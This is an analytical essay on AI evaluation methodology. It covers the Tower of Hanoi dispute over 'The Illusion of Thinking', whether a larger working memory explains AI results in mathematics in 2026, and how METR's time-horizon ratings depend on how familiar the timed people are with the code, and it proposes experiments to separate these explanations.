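An easier and usually better answer is to apply the same restriction to items that don't need the missing memory. Suppose a model scores 90% on both short and long items with its full context, but 85% on the short items and 40% on the long ones when it has to work from brief notes. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, scores on the short items should have fallen about as much as scores on the long ones. Most of the 50-point drop on the long items is therefore probably due to the loss of memory. Giving the model a few practice items would strengthen this argument.

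### How long is a Tower of Hanoi solution?

Evaluators can also restrict a model without meaning to. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. Some readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

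Most of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, since the smaller discs have to move out of its way and back. A puzzle with *n* discs therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their thinking. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

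| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The solution for 15 discs is too long for a model to have listed, even if it knew every move. A person writing one move per second would need nine hours. A score of zero on puzzles of this size therefore provides no information about a model's reasoning.

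### Output limits, missing tools and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the apparent collapse to the test's design. It cited the output limit and a case where a model stopped partway through a solution, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right, using under 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials for a firm estimate.

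Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can work through the problem. They compared the ban on tools to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand. This defence is fair if the aim is to test step-by-step execution, but weak if readers conclude that the models didn't understand the puzzle, since a person who could write the program would normally get credit for understanding it.

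*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) gives a better example of what tools can add. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It noticed that its first plan failed by simulating the crossing, then found a plan that worked. GPT-4o also had Python but never discovered that its plan was wrong, so having the tool was not enough.

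Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat even for six or more pairs, which makes the crossing impossible, and counted every attempt as a failure. They have since dropped those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

### Accuracy fell long before the limit

The output limit can't explain the main result, because the models were already failing at seven or eight discs. The 255-move solution for eight discs uses about 4% of the limit, and even 20,000 tokens of thinking would leave plenty of room. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the theoretical limit, and suggested that the models had stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. That could explain unfinished lists, but not illegal moves. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came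 around move 40 or 50.

Khan and colleagues suggested that small errors had accumulated. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 discs without a mistake. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. Even if it had solved only 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate per move would give it a 66% chance with eight discs, but its actual score was close to zero. It also sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Its errors must have become more frequent in larger puzzles.

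The River Crossing results also cast doubt on length as the explanation. The models made mistakes in puzzles with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves far fewer safe crossings to choose from.

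### Removing the suspected obstacles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together began to have trouble at four discs and often moved back and forth without making progress.

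In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed the need to keep track of the discs. After every move, software showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.1 the new position and blocked illegal moves. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often went in circles. The researchers ran each test only once and didn't use the reasoning versions of the models in this part, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. But forgetting where the discs were can't explain the circling, because the models saw the position after every move.

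It may have lost track of its plan, however. The position shows where the discs are but not which one the solver was trying to free, and people's errors on this puzzle come mainly from managing such goals. Giving the models the method should help with that, but Shojaee and colleagues had already tried this and found that accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models a method and also had them make one move at a time:

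| | All moves in one answer | One or a few moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No method given | Collapse at about 7 or 8 discs | Failures from about 8 discs |
| Method given | Collapse at about the same size | At most 8% errors on any move, up to 12 discs |

The bottom right figure is for o4-mini and the others are for different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. An error rate of 8% would still ruin a long solution, but voting can remove most such errors when they are occasional. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues similarly combined single moves with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

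The models could therefore apply the rule, but not hundreds of times in a row without help. Lawsen would call the missing ability typing, while Shojaee and colleagues count it as reasoning. A long solution does have great reasoning depth, because each move depends on the position left by the previous one, but every step is easy. The Apple experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long chains of simple steps, but poor evidence that they could not reason. It also didn't test people, who might make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves if they had no discs to look at.

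### Newer models on the same puzzles

Long puzzles remained difficult for later models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles got larger, often by more than half, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The models' context windows ranged from 128,000 tokens to over a million.

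GPT-5.2 got further in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, but with a great deal of support. Using their look-ahead method, it solved every checkers puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. Each solution at the largest size used over 43 million tokens. GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, so it might need less support at a higher setting. Current models still have a related weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lose track of repeated swaps in *StateBench*.

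Output limits still matter. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens, twice as many as the models in the Apple experiment, but doubling the limit allows only one more disc. At ten tokens a move, they could list the solution for 13 discs but not for 14. The solution for 15 would fit easily in their million-token context windows, but they couldn't write it in one answer. An evaluator who wants to test larger puzzles has to let the model continue over several answers or write a program. The evaluator should also check whether each failed attempt contains a wrong move or stops too soon.

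## Whether memory explains AI results in mathematics and long software tasks

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and finished software tasks that take people days. A dispute began about why they succeed, similar to the one over why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi. One explanation is that the models have far more memory than people but may not reason any better.

### Piffer's argument

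In *AI Isn’t Outthinking Mathematicians. It’s Out-Remembering Them* (August 2026), the commentator Davide Piffer argues that some of what looks like superior reasoning in AI may come from escaping a limit on human memory. A proof requires keeping track of assumptions, intermediate results, exceptions and cases. People can hold only a few of these in mind, while a model's context window can contain the whole problem, hundreds of equations and several abandoned approaches. In support, the essay cites studies in which children's working memory predicted their later numeracy even after allowing for IQ.

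The essay's argument is more qualified than its title. Piffer accepts that training and better reasoning strategies may explain part of the success, that models miss things in long contexts, and that they are bad at retaining a number without writing it down.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with "an unaided human". Mathematicians have paper, libraries and computers, and they can spend years on a problem. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, stayed open from 1859 to 2026, but not because mathematicians had nowhere to write. A better argument is that a mathematician with 300 pages of notes still can't use them as readily as a model uses its context. That could matter a lot in a long proof, but the model still has to identify what an equation is useful for.

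Knowledge, speed and parallel search could also explain the results, and none of them depends on the size of the context window. A model has learned from far more published mathematics than anyone could read, it works through an idea in minutes, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once.

### What mathematicians have said

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Many mathematicians responded within days, and Proofs and Prompts collected their responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

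Roman Sauer's reaction supports a different memory explanation from Piffer's. Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The technique and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". A model that applies a specialist's technique to unrelated problems is benefiting from wide knowledge, which comes mostly from training and not from a large context window. Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative", since someone still had to see that the technique applied.

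In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) refers to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", which is hard to reconcile with the view that the models merely remember more. But he made the remark in a blog post three days after the release, when nobody could have studied all 372.

One of the October results shows why the two views are hard to separate. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper introduces a new sieve (a method for sifting whole numbers) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That required both knowledge of the methods and reasoning about how to fit them together. A large context may also have helped with checking 199 pages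 of details, but we can't tell from the paper how much.

### A proof 17 million lines long

The full Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a four-page announcement of a proof found with Claude, along with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could keep 17 million lines in mind, so memory may seem to explain the result.

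But the model probably couldn't keep the whole proof in its context either. At an assumed ten tokens a line, the proof comes to 170 million tokens, or 170 times the context window of the leading public models. Once Lean has checked an intermediate result, later steps can use that result without its proof, so someone can write a very long proof while looking at only a small part of it at a time.

A much shorter version followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein, who checked both by computer, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original. At ten tokens a line, it would take up about 760,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary for proving the theorem, and line counts are a poor guide to how much anyone had to remember while discovering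 the proof. The short version doesn't show how much that was either, because a neat proof can come out of a long, messy search.

Alpöge also guided the approach, so we can't tell from the proof what the model would have done alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The remark seems to describe speed more than memory, but it is one participant's impression.

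### A proof that people understand

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture roughly implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

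The finished argument therefore doesn't exceed human memory, at least for experts who have it on paper. This counts against the idea that AI proofs succeed by keeping track of more than a person could ever follow. It is weaker evidence about the search for a proof, which may require remembering hundreds of failed attempts, because the experts received only the finished argument.

### Counterexamples and brute search

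If AI systems succeed mainly by trying many possibilities, we might expect them to do best at finding counterexamples. A single number that breaks a claim about all whole numbers is enough to disprove it, and a fast machine can test many candidates. Proving the claim usually takes an argument that covers every case at once.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked for this pattern in the 300 open problems that papers mention most and did not find it. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for the October release is similar, 78 of 372 or 21%, though the two counts probably overlap.

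These figures are good evidence against a crude version of the search explanation, in which the model tries examples until one works. But a model can also search through proof strategies, and a general theorem may be the one success among a thousand attempts. The figures also don't show whether memory played a role, and it could help with either kind of result.

The amount of computation is more informative about search. In September, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The October results took far less computation. Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, and conclude that OpenAI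 can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents on them. OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions for ten earlier results at about $2,000, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in October. If it spent three hours on each, it used about 32 hours of computation per success, including failed attempts. Even so, most of the results did not need parallel search on the Navier–Stokes scale. If a typical solution used several million tokens, no single context window held all of the working, so the model must have discarded or summarised some of it, or split the work between separate attempts.

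Full records of the model's work would help determine how much it relied on its earlier steps, but OpenAI published the prompts and a compressed summary of the attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

### An experiment for mathematics

The problems in such an experiment should be new, so that models can't have memorised the answers. First Proof, a test of research mathematics described in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), used previously unseen problems. The best model solved six of ten in June, before the autumn results. Models would still benefit from knowing thousands of techniques, so some problems should come from a newly invented theory with ten pages of definitions, to which little of the literature applies.

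An evaluator could then give the same model a million tokens per problem in three different ways:

| Condition | What the model can reread |
|---|---|
| One continuous attempt | All of its earlier working |
| Twenty sessions of 50,000 tokens | Two pages of its own notes, plus the current session |
| Twenty separate attempts of 50,000 tokens | Only the current attempt |

A problem counts as solved if any attempt produces a proof that Lean accepts. If the continuous attempt solves 60% of the problems and the other two conditions solve 20%, having all the working in context matters a lot, as Piffer's argument predicts. If the sessions with notes also solve 60%, the model needs no more storage than a mathematician with a notepad. If even the separate attempts solve 60%, repeated search is enough and continuity adds little. The model should practise with the notes first, so that unfamiliarity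 doesn't lower its score.

If the model does equally well on the invented theory, its knowledge of the literature can't be the main explanation. To test for speed, mathematicians could work on the same problems for a month, with their notes in a searchable file. If they eventually solve about as many as the model did in an afternoon, the model's advantage is mostly speed.

### How METR rates a software task

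Human memory affects software tests less obviously, because the most widely cited measure of AI progress in software is based on human working time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains the procedure for the 228 tasks that METR used until the autumn.

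Typically about four people attempt each task against the clock, with an automatic program to score the result. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no usable timing, as for 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's value instead. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve:

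log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how much each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds. The time horizon is the *t* at which the log-odds are zero, meaning a 50% chance of success.

METR's method largely excludes two of the rival explanations, repeated attempts and speed. The curve uses the average success of separate runs, so a model gains almost nothing from succeeding once in a hundred attempts. The time the model takes isn't part of the formula, though runs have a time limit. Knowledge can still affect the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they look up fewer things. If people spend half an hour reading the manual of a tool that the model knows from training, the task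 is rated as longer but is no harder for the model.

### Reading unfamiliar code

Reading code can lengthen the time people take in the same way. Suppose a bug fix changes six lines in a program of 20,000. The programmer who maintains it opens the right file and finishes in 20 minutes. A contractor who has never seen the program spends 100 minutes learning how it works, then makes the same change in 20 minutes. A model can read the whole program, about 200,000 tokens, before it starts writing.

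Much of the 100 minutes goes to finding the relevant parts of the program, forgetting what a function does and looking it up again, though understanding a program also takes reasoning. METR tested how much familiarity matters by giving contractors a handful of issues from its own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

The choice of people can change a model's rating just as much. In this invented example, contractors take six times as long as maintainers on every task:

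| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 73% |
| B | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 50% |
| C | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 27% |

The model's time horizon is 20 minutes based on the maintainers' completion times and two hours based on the contractors'. If a later model completes task C in half of its attempts, its horizon doubles on either measure, to 40 minutes or four hours, so the trend is the same. The trends differ if unfamiliarity slows contractors by a larger factor on longer tasks. If task C took the contractor eight hours instead of four, the later model's horizon would be four times the earlier one's based on the contractors' times, but still only twice based on the maintainers'.

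The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but little or no background in the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or freelancer. It says that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a normal job. The tasks are self-contained, so most probably require less reading than an issue in a large code base. The factor of 5 to 18 therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole suite.

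Differences among the people METR timed matter less than familiarity with the code. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

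### The latest horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few long tasks. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

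On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

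Estimates of how long tasks take people are least certain for these tasks. Cotra notes that times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured, and cost is an obvious reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. An expert who guesses that a task takes a week must also guess how much of that week is spent learning the code.

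Even within the range METR can measure, equal steps on the scale don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Perhaps people spend many of the extra minutes in the lower range reading and looking things up, which adds little difficulty for a model, but nobody has tested that.

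The models do worse on tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A person with a vast memory and ordinary judgement might have the same strengths and weaknesses, but the more usual explanation is that the models have trained mostly on tasks a computer can score.

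The choice of people whose times are used to measure horizons may also contribute to a dispute about horizons in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's scale to the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark. But if the internal figures use the times of employees who already know the code, a familiarity factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

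### An experiment for software

Writing out intermediate steps clearly matters for long tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any steps before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon for frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so three minutes and a working week aren't directly comparable. Preventing models from writing steps also reduces the computation they can do before answering, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to memory.

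A cleaner experiment would use tasks that all take an unfamiliar contractor about two hours, but for different reasons. Half would require a small fix in a large program, and half would involve a subtle fault in a 200-line program. A second group of contractors would get two paid days to study the programs before being timed. If they took 20 minutes on the large programs but still about two hours on the small ones, the evaluator would know that most of the two-hour rating for the large programs came from unfamiliarity.

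The model would then attempt both sets. If it succeeded on 80% of the large programs and 40% of the small ones, its score on METR's scale would include credit for reading, because both sets are rated at two hours. Equal scores would suggest that the reading burden hardly distorts the scale. To control for knowledge, half of each set could use an invented programming language, with the same 20-page manual given to the people and the model.

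METR's published results are consistent with such a difference. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and the amount of reading may be one reason. With 40 tasks and four contractors per task, the first round of timing would take 320 hours, a tenth of what 50 new 32-hour tasks would require.
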